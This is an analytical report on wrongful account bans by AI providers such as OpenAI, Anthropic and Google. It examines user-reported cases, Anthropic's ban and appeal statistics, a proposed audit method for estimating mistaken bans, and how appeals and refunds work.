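log4j's defence was that OpenAI's tools had served only for reverse engineering on log4j's own machine, never for finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI banned someone for investigating a television. But CafeF points out that log4j's post announcing the ban did not mention the television, and that OpenAI has not confirmed what it flagged. Elsewhere log4j spoke of working with various program files and wanting to know what had happened. The television is the most colourful explanation of the ban, and may even be the right one, but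 there is no direct evidence for it.

Comments by OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni support log4j's case. On 26 October, three days after the ban, he wrote on X that the blocks were mostly accidental and that a fix was under way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he also said Codex allows reverse engineering and that nobody should lose an account just for doing it. He came close to admitting that OpenAI's systems were blocking people for something its rules permit. If log4j's description is complete, the ban was wrongful under the definition used here.

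The engineer was commenting generally, not reporting a finding about one account. Gaining full control of a locked device can involve exploiting a flaw in it, and only the logs would show whether Codex helped with that. Even a careful user couldn't easily have known what OpenAI allowed. On 24 October someone asked OpenAI to state whether people with ordinary access may analyse the software on their own devices and take full control of them, or must first join Daybreak, its programme for vetted security defenders.

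### Claims that the provider has not confirmed

The other "cyber abuse" cases are supported only by the users' own accounts. They include two mentioned earlier, those of xiehysh's team, which was testing its own app, and the recruiter who pasted in penetration testers' résumés. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter also says that OpenAI rejected the appeal with a sentence identical to one other users had quoted from unrelated cases. The recruiter concluded from this that nobody had read the appeal. That may be true, but people who read appeals also send standard replies. As with xiehysh, an OpenAI employee moved the discussion into a private ticket and closed the thread.

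*Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* is a post by a doctoral student who researches the security of language models, including sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree with users. According to the post, OpenAI closed the student's account for cyber abuse, which froze prepaid API credit and cut off more than two years of conversations. Some hours later, OpenAI wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account," but the account stayed closed.

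The student, who lost two years of work, believes that a human reviewer had cleared the case but that an earlier automated "final decision" kept the account locked. This is possible, but the email, as quoted, withdraws only a warning. OpenAI may have recorded the warning and the ban separately, and cancelled the warning without reconsidering the ban. It might also have had another reason for the ban. The public thread ends with an OpenAI employee promising to investigate.

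These posts are somewhat credible because the users offered to let OpenAI check their claims. The recruiter offered job postings, the prompts and proof of owning the company's web domain. The student cited a ticket number for OpenAI's retraction. Someone who invented a story would gain little by directing OpenAI to records that could disprove it. But a sincere user can still break a rule unknowingly, or leave out a conversation they consider trivial.

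#### The closures of November 2026

On 7 November 2026, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber tried to log in and saw the error "account_deactivated". The subscriber reported receiving no warning or explanation, and suspected the cause was connecting through a VPN with servers in several countries. According to a Ukrainian report, Мінфін's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), the user denied sharing the account and protected it with a hardware security key. OpenAI's support team replied that such cases needed individual review, but did not publicly give a reason.

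*Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian report, describes a user whom OpenAI allegedly banned for a supposed link to a previously closed account. Another user, who claimed to have paid for ChatGPT for about four years, said OpenAI rejected two appeals, one in about a minute. The report also mentions that Claude users complained in October of being banned while using VPNs.

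EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) covers a wider range of cases and shows how rough this evidence is. One user claimed to have had a Pro account for five years, but ChatGPT was not yet four years old. The user may have been counting from an earlier OpenAI account or may have been mistaken. The closures also included team accounts "shared among users". OpenAI's listed reasons for bans include passing accounts or API keys to others, so some of these closures may have been correct.

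The VPN theory is also weak. According to OpenAI's help pages, its protection against attacks can block VPN addresses, but blocking a connection doesn't close the account. A VPN could contribute to a ban indirectly, by making one person seem to log in from several countries or from a country OpenAI doesn't support. But many people use VPNs, so finding several VPN users among the banned would prove little unless VPN use was more common among them than among OpenAI's customers generally. OpenAI had not said how many accounts it closed or whether the closures were connected. A sudden wave of complaints may reflect a faulty system, a deliberate campaign against abuse, or one popular post that prompted people with unrelated bans to speak up.

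#### Google's coding tools

Google's cases are different because the users admit doing what the rule forbids. *Request for Account Review* (2026) describes a user losing access to two of Google's coding products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, in mid-April 2026. The user had connected a Google account to opencode, an open-source coding tool, which involved passing on the credentials that prove a user has logged in. The user says Google sent no notice, and worked out the likely reason only after researching the error message.

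Like the Google user in the first section, this author claims not to have known the rule. Both may be telling the truth, and cutting off a paying customer for an honest mistake is severe. But if the author's explanation is correct, Google's system detected what it was meant to detect. The lack of warning is a better reason to complain, because a single email would probably have stopped someone who now promises to use only official tools. The ban was also much less severe than losing a whole Google account, since, as described, it affected only coding tools.

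### Writers and fiction

None of the cases above involves a person who claims to have been writing a novel, playing out a story or editing someone else's manuscript. This is poor evidence that such bans are rare, because many of the complaints come from OpenAI's developer forum or from technology reporters, who are both more likely to hear from programmers than from novelists. Writers also have a reason to stay quiet. A developer whom OpenAI wrongly accuses of hacking can laugh about it with colleagues, but someone whose notice mentions child exploitation may not want to post it, even anonymously.

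The rules cover subjects that writers need. One version of OpenAI's help page on deactivations lists "Nudity and sexual content", "Child exploitation" and "Violence and self-harm" among common violations. From that page alone, a writer can't tell whether a story about murder counts as violence or whether a memoir of childhood abuse counts as exploitation. By contrast, Anthropic's rule against explicit scenes, described earlier, is clear.

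Editors could also be wrongly banned. One might paste in a chapter in which an adult grooms a teenager and ask whether the dialogue is convincing. Like the recruiter, the editor is only doing a job, and someone else wrote the alarming words. A classifier that scores only the text would give the chapter the same score if it came from someone who wanted the scene for its own sake.

Wrongful bans are most serious for users flagged over child safety. Providers have good reason to tolerate more false positives here than elsewhere, because missing real abuse is much worse than wrongly banning a novelist. But the accusation is also more damaging than one of reselling access, and Anthropic reports some of what it detects to an outside clearinghouse, so an error could cause harm that restoring the account wouldn't fix.

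### Patterns in the cases

Most of the notices gave users only a general reason, if any. The recruiter's and log4j's mentioned cyber abuse, Steinberger's mentioned suspicious signals, and the Pro subscriber in November saw an error code. In the case described in the first section, Google's notice identified the third-party tool, so the user could admit what had happened and ask for leniency. The recruiter had to guess the reason and defended the résumés, so the appeal may not have addressed what actually triggered the ban.

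Vague notices also make it harder for outsiders to judge the cases. Nearly every explanation in this section, from the television to the VPN, began as a banned user's theory. Reporters repeat these theories because providers won't discuss individual accounts, and other users who read them may use them to explain their own bans. Several people's guesses can then look like independent evidence.

A ban also often affects more than the account or activity that prompted it. All of Belo's staff lost access to Claude at once. The doctoral student reports losing chat history and prepaid API credit through the same decision. The Russian report's example is the most worrying, if accurate, because OpenAI would have closed an account for its supposed connection to another one. Companies have to link accounts because a banned fraudster could otherwise open a new one right away. But someone wrongly linked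 to a fraudster will struggle to disprove the connection without knowing what it was based on.

The quickest individual reversals came after publicity. Steinberger and Molina both posted on X and had their accounts back within a day. Molina concluded that "Twitter is a service". He may be right that the attention sped things up, since a viral complaint gives a company a strong incentive to review a ban. But he had also submitted an appeal, which Anthropic referred to in its email, so no one can know how long he would have waited without posting. Publicity doesn't always work. The press covered log4j's ban in several languages, but no restoration is known.

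Successful private appeals rarely become public, because people who recover their accounts within a day have little reason to post about it. In one of the few known examples, relayed by CafeF, someone replying to log4j claimed that OpenAI reopened an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Public posts don't show how common such quick reversals are. If they are common, the public cases exaggerate both how long mistakes last and how much publicity matters; otherwise, those cases may be typical.

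These cases can't show which provider makes the most mistakes. OpenAI appears most often in this section partly because it runs a public forum where users post their ticket numbers and employees reply. A company without such a forum could ban just as many innocent people and leave far less evidence.

Even a reversal doesn't prove that the user was harmless. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked at least until a hearing on 6 May. Freiberger's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had earlier suspended the man over weapons and then reversed its decision, before he made the fake psychological reports at issue in the case. The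 earlier suspension may have been a mistake, since someone can harass another person without committing a weapons violation. But anyone who treated reversals as proof of innocence would have counted him as a legitimate user.

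## How many bans are mistaken?

No AI provider has published an estimate of how many of its bans are wrongful. The closest thing is Anthropic's half-yearly totals of accounts banned, appeals received, and overturns, meaning appeals that ended with the ban reversed. The last three columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturns as share of bans |
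|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The overturn rates are approximate. Anthropic doesn't say whether the overturns reported for a half-year come from appeals made in that half-year, and someone who appealed in late June may not have had an answer until July. When appeals are rising quickly, this delay makes the overturn rate look too low. It is also unclear whether a user who appeals twice counts once or twice.

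### Why reversals don't reveal the number of mistakes

Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of its bans in early 2026, but the share that were mistaken could be higher, because at least 96.5% of the bans drew no appeal. Some of the users who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules. Others may have missed the email, expected to lose, or used a free account for a few questions and then moved to another chatbot. The figures don't show how many of these users were innocent.

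Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same totals. The Anthropic Verdict, an anonymous essay accusing Anthropic of indifference to individuals, calculates that the company did not restore 99.88% of the accounts it banned in the second half of 2025. The arithmetic is right, and the writer grants that not every ban is wrongful. But a provider that never made a mistake would restore none of the accounts it banned. A high share of permanent bans is unjust only if many of the banned users were innocent, and the figure doesn't show whether they were.

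Fake accounts make the totals even harder to interpret. Anthropic counts accounts, not people, so one fraudster who registers 10,000 accounts with a script adds 10,000 bans. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, nearly as many as Anthropic's total for early 2026, though on much larger services. If 10 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were on bulk fakes and none of those bans were reversed, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining bans, about eight times the share in the table. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many of the accounts were fake.

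Not every reversal corrects a mistake. A reviewer can restore a fraudster with a good story, or wrongly reject a penetration tester who has no proof of a client's permission. A reviewer might also be lenient and restore someone who did break a rule but has promised to stop. In that case, the original ban was not wrongful under the definition used here.

### From 42,000 to 1.2 million, or more

The only count available for early 2026 is the 42,000 reversals. To include mistaken bans that weren't appealed, we could apply the appellants' 10.6% overturn rate to all 11.4 million bans, which gives about 1.2 million mistakes.

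The true number of mistaken bans could fall outside the range between these two figures. The larger one is based on the assumptions that people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. Innocent people probably appeal more often than the operators of fake accounts, which would make 1.2 million too high. But if reviewers rejected many innocent people's appeals, more than 10.6% of the appellants were innocent, which would make it too low. The smaller figure, 42,000, isn't strictly a minimum because some of those reversals may have been lenient or mistaken.

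The next table shows how little readers can infer from the published totals about how many bans are mistaken. Its three columns are invented scenarios, each consistent with Anthropic's figures for early 2026.

| | Few mistakes | Same rate as appellants | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 50,000 | 1.2 million | 2 million |
| Wrongful share of all bans | 0.4% | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 40,000 | 42,000 | 100,000 |
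| Wrongly banned users restored | 38,000 | 42,000 | 40,000 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 358,000 | 356,000 | 298,000 |
| Rightly banned users restored | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| **Total appeals** | **398,000** | **398,000** | **398,000** |
| **Total overturns** | **42,000** | **42,000** | **42,000** |

In the "few mistakes" column, four out of five wrongly banned users appeal, and nearly all of those win. In the "many mistakes" column, only one in twenty does, and most of those lose. The second column has 40 times as many wrongful bans as the first, but Anthropic's published totals would be the same in both cases.

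I think a figure below 1.2 million is more likely, because fake accounts created in bulk probably make up a good part of the 11.4 million banned accounts. But that is a guess about whom Anthropic bans, and someone who thinks its reviewers reject most innocent people's appeals could reasonably guess higher.

### What changed in 2026

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold. Appeals rose by nearly as much, and the number of overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain any of these increases.

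Some of the rise in bans must come from Anthropic having more customers. The company has disclosed only that its monthly users in the EU averaged "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025. Without a user count, outsiders can't calculate how much of the rise comes from growth, or whether the average customer became more likely to lose an account.

Anthropic also changed how it describes the bans it counts. In February and August 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. In January 2026, it added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If it began counting new kinds of bans then, that might help explain why the total for late 2025 was double the previous one. It wouldn't explain the eightfold jump half a year later, when the description was unchanged.

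Child-safety enforcement is also too small to explain it. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse in early 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about one in 750.

A campaign against bulk sign-ups or unauthorised resellers could easily produce ten million extra bans. But there was about one appeal for every 29 bans, almost the same as half a year earlier. If nearly all the extra accounts were abandoned throwaways, appeals should have grown much more slowly than bans. Either the operators of fake accounts also appeal, perhaps using scripts, or the extra bans reached many real customers.

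At the previous overturn rate of 3.3%, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, 29,000 fewer than the actual number. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them by giving its reviewers more information or telling them to be more generous. It could also have closed tens of thousands of accounts because of a single faulty rule and then restored them, much as OpenAI did in June, though not necessarily on the same scale. Meta had a similar problem in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period".

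According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, the social network's engineers re-examine an automated rule if complaint or overturn rates change significantly. A tripling would surely qualify. Anthropic may have investigated privately, but it hasn't published an investigation. Monthly figures would help distinguish one bad rule, which would cause a spike, from a gradual change in how reviewers work. Figures for each reason for a ban would help even more.

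### What other providers publish

OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* gives exact counts of other things for early 2026, including 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency government requests for user data, but not of bans, appeals or overturned bans. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes penalties and appeals but gives no counts either. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, an anonymous campaign page that collects such figures, records the same gap.

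OpenAI reports on its enforcement in the EU under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, but its counting rules make it hard to tell how many bans it issued. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspensions can include users who were warned but kept their accounts. If it takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each separately.

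For 2024, OpenAI wrote a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" but gave no error rate for account closures. It said trained staff typically review the individual violations that may lead to a closure. The figures in the section, such as a 42% improvement on an internal test, are about a model that moderates custom versions of ChatGPT and don't measure how often OpenAI closes accounts by mistake.

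Anthropic also files a DSA report, but it covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company notes that the standard template doesn't always suit this kind of service. So neither company's European report can stand in for a worldwide count of bans and mistakes.

Reporting on ChatGPT may improve. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules that follow. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU. A clear count of European bans would therefore allow at least a rough rate per user.

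No public totals are known for bans from Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or Meta's AI assistant. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the services that the EU has designated as very large, and X's report covers the social network. Google does publish a total for advertisers. Its *Ads Safety Report* states that the company suspended 2 million advertiser accounts in the EU in 2025.

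Microsoft publishes more useful figures, though not specifically for AI. According to its *Digital Safety Content Report*, the company suspended, blocked or restricted 22,651 consumer accounts in 2025 over child sexual abuse imagery or grooming, and reinstated 15.08% of them (about 3,400) after appeals. The services named in the report include OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox, but not Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

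The 15.08% is a share of all the accounts Microsoft acted against, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is 0.37%, not 10.6%. Someone who loses years of email has more reason to appeal than someone who loses a chatbot, and Anthropic's total may include many fake accounts, so the gap doesn't show that Microsoft is 40 times as careless. But if most of Microsoft's reinstatements corrected mistakes, the company wrongly acted against roughly one in seven of the accounts it accused of the gravest offence. That makes the earlier worry about writers and parents more serious. Microsoft reinstated 6.67% of the accounts it acted against for violent extremism, so an overall rate can hide large differences between grounds.

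### Why overturn rates are hard to compare

Social networks and online marketplaces publish far more about appeals, though mostly appeals over posts and product listings. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the law's first two years. Anthropic's 10.6% looks low by comparison.

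The overturn rate depends heavily on what people are appealing. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compares the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users contested, TikTok 46.2%, and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%. SHEIN isn't necessarily ten times as inaccurate as YouTube, because the two may receive different kinds of appeals. A marketplace may take down a listing and put it back once the seller supplies a missing document. A video site may receive many hopeless complaints, which lower its overturn rate without making its original decisions any more accurate. YouTube suspended users more than 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded complaints".

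Independent reviewers should be a better check, and they find against platforms more often. The European Commission reports that out-of-court dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard counts 7,770 decided disputes, of which platforms lost 85.5%. Those disputes are a tiny, self-selected group compared with the 45 million complaints that platforms decided internally, and they probably include many of the strongest cases.

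Some of those losses also happened by default. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. In some of these cases the centre had reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform, but in others the platform had sent nothing, so the centre ruled for the user. The problem is worst for account bans. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre writes that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of suspension cases. An overturned ban may therefore show only that the platform didn't defend its decision.

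### An audit that would answer the question

Meta already does much of what is needed to measure mistaken bans, but for posts rather than accounts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content it has acted against and has people decide again whether each item broke the rules. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts precision, the share of actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

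Meta had earlier reported its mistakes as a share of all content, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people produced. The two figures are compatible because Meta takes no action against most posts. An AI provider could likewise report a reassuringly small number by dividing its wrongful bans by all its users, but someone who has just lost an account needs to know what share of bans were wrong.

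To measure that share, a provider would draw a random sample of all its bans, including the great majority that nobody appealed. Reviewers would decide each case again without knowing the original decision or whether the user had appealed. The provider should mix in some accounts it never banned, since reviewers who know every case is a ban may assume guilt. Two people would judge each account independently and a third would settle disagreements, as at Meta.

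The sample can be surprisingly small. If *p* is the expected share of wrongful bans and *E* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of bans needed for a 95% confidence range is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

With *p* at 10% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is about 865. The total number of bans hardly affects *n*, provided it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 1,000 would also easily distinguish between the three invented columns above, because it would contain about four wrongful bans if the true rate were 0.4%, about 106 at 10.6%, and about 175 at 17.5%.

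One sample of all bans wouldn't be enough, however, because it would include very few bans on rare grounds. Suppose a service issues 10 million bans for bulk sign-ups and 100,000 for hacking. A sample of 1,000 bans would include only about ten for hacking. If 1% of the sign-up bans and 20% of the hacking bans were wrongful, the combined error rate would be only about 1.2%, and a security researcher couldn't tell from that figure that one in five hacking bans was a mistake.

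The provider should therefore sample the bans on each ground separately. With six grounds and 1,000 bans from each, reviewers would examine 6,000 accounts. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every account, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about a year for two full-time employees. The sample would equal only 1.5% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in six months.

Reviewers' own mistakes are a bigger problem when wrongful bans are rare. If reviewers mistakenly clear 2% of correctly banned accounts, the audit will show an error rate of about 2% even if the provider made no errors. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean 228,000 correct bans counted as mistakes. The provider can estimate this effect by slipping in cases where it already knows the answer, such as test accounts on which its own staff deliberately broke the rules, and then correct the result.

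In the hardest cases, the decisive fact isn't in the logs. A reviewer who reads only the penetration tester's messages has no more access to the client's contract than the classifier had. Reviewers would need to ask such users for evidence, and many wouldn't reply. The audit should record those cases as unresolved, not as correct bans. If reviewers found 100 wrongful bans, 750 correct ones and 150 unresolved cases among 1,000 hacking bans, the wrongful share in that sample would be between 10% and 25%.

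## What happens when a banned user appeals?

For most banned users, an appeal is the first chance to show the provider evidence that isn't in its logs, such as a client's written permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept appeals and tell users where to send them, but they disclose very little about who reads them.

### The procedures

Anthropic shows its appeal form only to users who log in to claude.ai with the banned account. This probably stops strangers from appealing in someone else's name, but users who can't log in can't reach the form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can investigate further. The company sets no deadline and warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. It doesn't say whether users who lose an appeal can appeal again.

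The screen that links to the form also lets a banned consumer export their data or delete the account. Exporting first makes sense because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for Europe allow it to delete a user's data after ending their access. Deleting the account before appealing could be a mistake, since the conversations may be the user's best evidence.

When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, its members can log in and click "Request a review". Belo's technology chief mentioned only a Google Form in April 2026, so the button may have been added later. Anthropic handles disputes about warnings by email.

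Users banned by OpenAI see a login message saying that their account "has been deleted or deactivated". People who deleted their own accounts see the same message, so OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* advises checking the inbox and spam folder for an email from the company, which should contain an appeal link. People who can't open the email can use a separate web form, and those who never received one can use the help-centre chat.

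OpenAI asks appellants for their user and organisation IDs, context about their usage, and details of any suspicious charges or break-in. Most of this would help someone whose account was hacked, but only the request for context gives someone whom a classifier misread a chance to explain. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible". On its content moderation page, it says only that it "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision. It does commit to reversing the penalty if an appeal succeeds.

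Google has separate procedures for closing an entire Google account and for cutting off its coding tools. *Your account is disabled* covers the first. The user signs in, reads an explanation, selects "Start Appeal" and can make their case in a text box. Google says that most reviews take two business days. For some violations, it considers up to two appeals and closes any after that. A user who loses and does nothing more faces permanent closure and possible deletion of the account.

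When Google bans someone from its coding tools, Antigravity and Gemini CLI, the rest of the account should keep working. The user sees an error message about a breach of the terms of service, with a link to an appeal form, as a log in *Account suspended (403 ToS) on Antigravity + Gemini CLI* shows. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google executive Varun Mohan said the company had cut off only Antigravity, while some users claimed to have lost their whole accounts. One user posted Google's email about the closure, but the email didn't include the exact reason, so the closure may have been unrelated to the ban.

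| | Where to appeal | Time promised | Second appeal | Data and payments | Not disclosed on the help pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Form, after logging in with the banned account | None | Not mentioned | Consumers can export data, with possible limits; no refund after a material breach | Who or what decides; the usual wait |
| **OpenAI** | Link in the email, or a web form | "As promptly as possible" | Not mentioned; support has refused some users | No export route described for banned users; prepaid credit is generally non-refundable | Who or what decides; any deadline for appealing |
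| **Google, entire account** | "Start Appeal", after signing in | Most take two business days | Up to two for some violations | Some users can download data; refunds not mentioned | Who or what decides the first appeal |
| **Google, coding tools** | Link in the error message | 24 to 72 hours, according to one user | Unknown | The rest of the account should keep working | Who or what decides; what evidence counts |

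The last column matters most to users wrongly banned by software, because they want a person to review the ban. Anthropic names a team for appeals, but the team could read every appeal itself or use software to sort them. Google says "a Google reviewer" re-evaluates a second appeal, which suggests a person may not have read the first.

In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that appeals against closed accounts "are reviewed by a human agent". In the cover letter to its 2025 report, OpenAI mentions only automated systems with "human oversight" and doesn't promise that a person decides appeals. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI stopped using people, because the letter accompanies more detailed templates.

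### What users report

The outcomes below come from users, and the companies have confirmed few of the details.

Some OpenAI users say their appeals were rejected almost instantly. Vetalsmirnov, in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, reports losing an API account and a ChatGPT Plus account, then receiving a rejection "within seconds" containing the words "the original decision stands". *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026) quotes the same phrase from an almost immediate reply to an appeal that included attachments. Sungat, the developer with unused credit, answered questions from an AI support agent and had the appeal rejected in under 24 hours. OpenAI told Sungat that it would consider no further appeals.

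Others waited much longer. According to the campaign site No AI Lockout, its author's father, a paying Claude subscriber, waited three to four weeks and sent several follow-up emails. Anthropic cited "suspicious signals associated with your account" in its original notice and a violation of the Usage Policy in its final reply, but did not identify a specific rule in either. In *Request for Account Review*, the person who had connected a Google account to opencode was still seeking a review, apparently about two months after the ban. They say they never received a reinstatement form, so they may never have entered the official process.

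A decision on an appeal can also fail to reach the user. IneedmyAccountback reports in *ChatGPT Pro account deactivated during second month of subscription without specific explanation* that OpenAI's support team kept telling them to check their spam folder for a specialist's decision. The user checked the mail server's logs and found that no such email had arrived.

Two users received appeal replies that didn't fit their cases. On 26 June, OpenAI banned the user who wrote the *Pro 5x* post. Four days later, it told them it couldn't consider their appeal because more than 180 days had passed. OpenAI's help page about deactivations doesn't mention this limit. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber says OpenAI first replied that the ban was an error and that access would be restored, but it wasn't. Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and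 would accept no more appeals, although the account was closed.

The doctoral student described earlier received a similar email. A mix-up in OpenAI's appeals system might explain both cases. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, people contest warnings through an email link or the web form also used to appeal bans, so an employee or a program could choose the wrong standard reply. As in the student's case, though, the warning and the ban may have been separate decisions.

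Appealing a ban from Google's coding tools may be closer to promising good behaviour than to defending yourself. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* describes a form with a checkbox but no field for an explanation. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), another user reports being told that the account would be reactivated 24 to 72 hours after submitting the form, but it was still suspended after 90 hours. This process is much more useful to someone who broke a rule unknowingly and agrees to stop than to someone who denies breaking it.

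The user who complained about the checkbox did regain access, but it's unclear why. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, someone who appears to work for Google announces a "system-wide automated unban" for accounts that lost access over third-party tools. A user could have regained access that way even if their appeal hadn't persuaded anyone.

### Does a fast refusal mean that nobody read the appeal?

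A rejection within seconds is strong evidence that no person read that appeal, because nobody could open the case, look at the attachments and decide that quickly. It is weaker evidence that no person ever examined the case, because OpenAI might have an employee review some accounts before closing them, then refuse appeals against those bans automatically. The full sentence quoted in the *Pro 5x* post, "We have already reviewed your appeal and the original decision stands", could fit such a system. It could also come from software that wrongly classified a first appeal as a repeat. Either way, OpenAI would have decided the appeal without reading the user's defence.

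Identical wording is weaker evidence of automation, since people send standard replies too. Sungat's appeal was refused within 24 hours, which either a person or a program could have done.

Madbaron took an automatic reply as a sign that no human had looked at the case. An OpenAI employee mentioned a manual review but did not say whether it came before or after the appeal, so both accounts may be right.

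A quick decision can also favour the user. mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* relays the story of a Russian user whom Anthropic banned immediately after checking their passport. The user appealed with a text GPT had helped write, and Anthropic restored the account about three hours later. Users are unlikely to complain about automation when they get their accounts back, but this decision may have been no more careful than the fast refusals.

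The original ban may have been correct. The user was connecting from Russia through a VPN and thought that location might have caused the ban. If Anthropic's location rules applied to this user, its reviewers were lenient in restoring the account.

### What comes back after a successful appeal

The Russian user got the account back on the free plan. Anthropic refunded $78.97 for the unused part of the Max subscription, and the user then paid $100 to subscribe again. OpenAI also gave the security worker it had banned in June 2026 their account back on a free plan. A refund fairly compensates users for unused time but not for lost work, and they may have to pay more than the refund to subscribe again.

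Users who lose their appeals have a weaker claim to their money. Under Anthropic's European terms, a subscriber removed for a "material breach" gets no refund. If Anthropic ends the subscription with 30 days' notice, it refunds the remaining period. A wrongly banned user could argue that no breach occurred, but would first have to convince Anthropic, which has already rejected the appeal. Anthropic's terms for the United States and many other countries make payments non-refundable except where the terms or the law provide otherwise. People who subscribed through an app store have to follow the store's refund rules.

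New European subscribers may have another option, because Anthropic's terms let them cancel for any reason within 14 days and get a refund, minus a charge for what they have used. The terms don't specify how this right works after a ban.

OpenAI says prepaid credit normally expires a year after purchase, and its terms don't provide for extra time while an account is closed, so a user who wins a slow appeal could return to a smaller balance. In *My account has been deactivated*, a user reports that about $400 is locked in an OpenAI account and that nobody has acknowledged their appeal after several days. The refund requests from Sungat and Madbaron went to specialists, and the outcomes aren't public. IneedmyAccountback worried that OpenAI would keep charging for a Pro subscription they couldn't log in to cancel.

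Google's appeals page doesn't cover subscriptions. The user in *Appeal for Account Suspension / Request for Account Restoration*, who had recently bought an annual plan, had to ask on a public forum how to cancel it and get a refund for the unused months.

The three companies also differ in how banned users can get their data. Anthropic has the export screen described above. Google may offer a download, but can refuse it for violations such as child sexual exploitation or account hijacking. The user in *Pro 5x* couldn't log in to use ChatGPT's export tool, so they tried OpenAI's privacy portal. The portal gave them a reference number for the help centre, which replied with an article on how to export data. The user never found a working route, though OpenAI may have had one that its support staff didn't mention.

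### Answering an unknown accusation

A banned user who doesn't know the accusation has to guess what to deny. Vetalsmirnov, who ran a small bot that wrote video scripts, defended its content, its low traffic and the security of its API key, each of which answers a different accusation. The *Pro 5x* post suggested that Codex might have read something suspicious in a project folder. IneedmyAccountback, who was building defensive security tools, suspected that OpenAI had misread security terms but also considered a billing problem and a system error. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* described the user's search of their own computer for opencode and OpenClaw, and included the empty results to show that neither was installed.

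These efforts can easily address the wrong issue. If Google flagged the last user for opening several sessions at once, the absence of OpenClaw is irrelevant.

Suppose a provider closes the penetration tester's account for "cyber abuse" and gives no further explanation. In the previous month, the tester asked how to exploit a client's login page, logged in through a VPN, and lent a colleague an API key. A coding agent also opened a file of malware while listing a client's folder. The malware caused the ban, but the tester assumes the login page question did and appeals with the contract that authorised the test.

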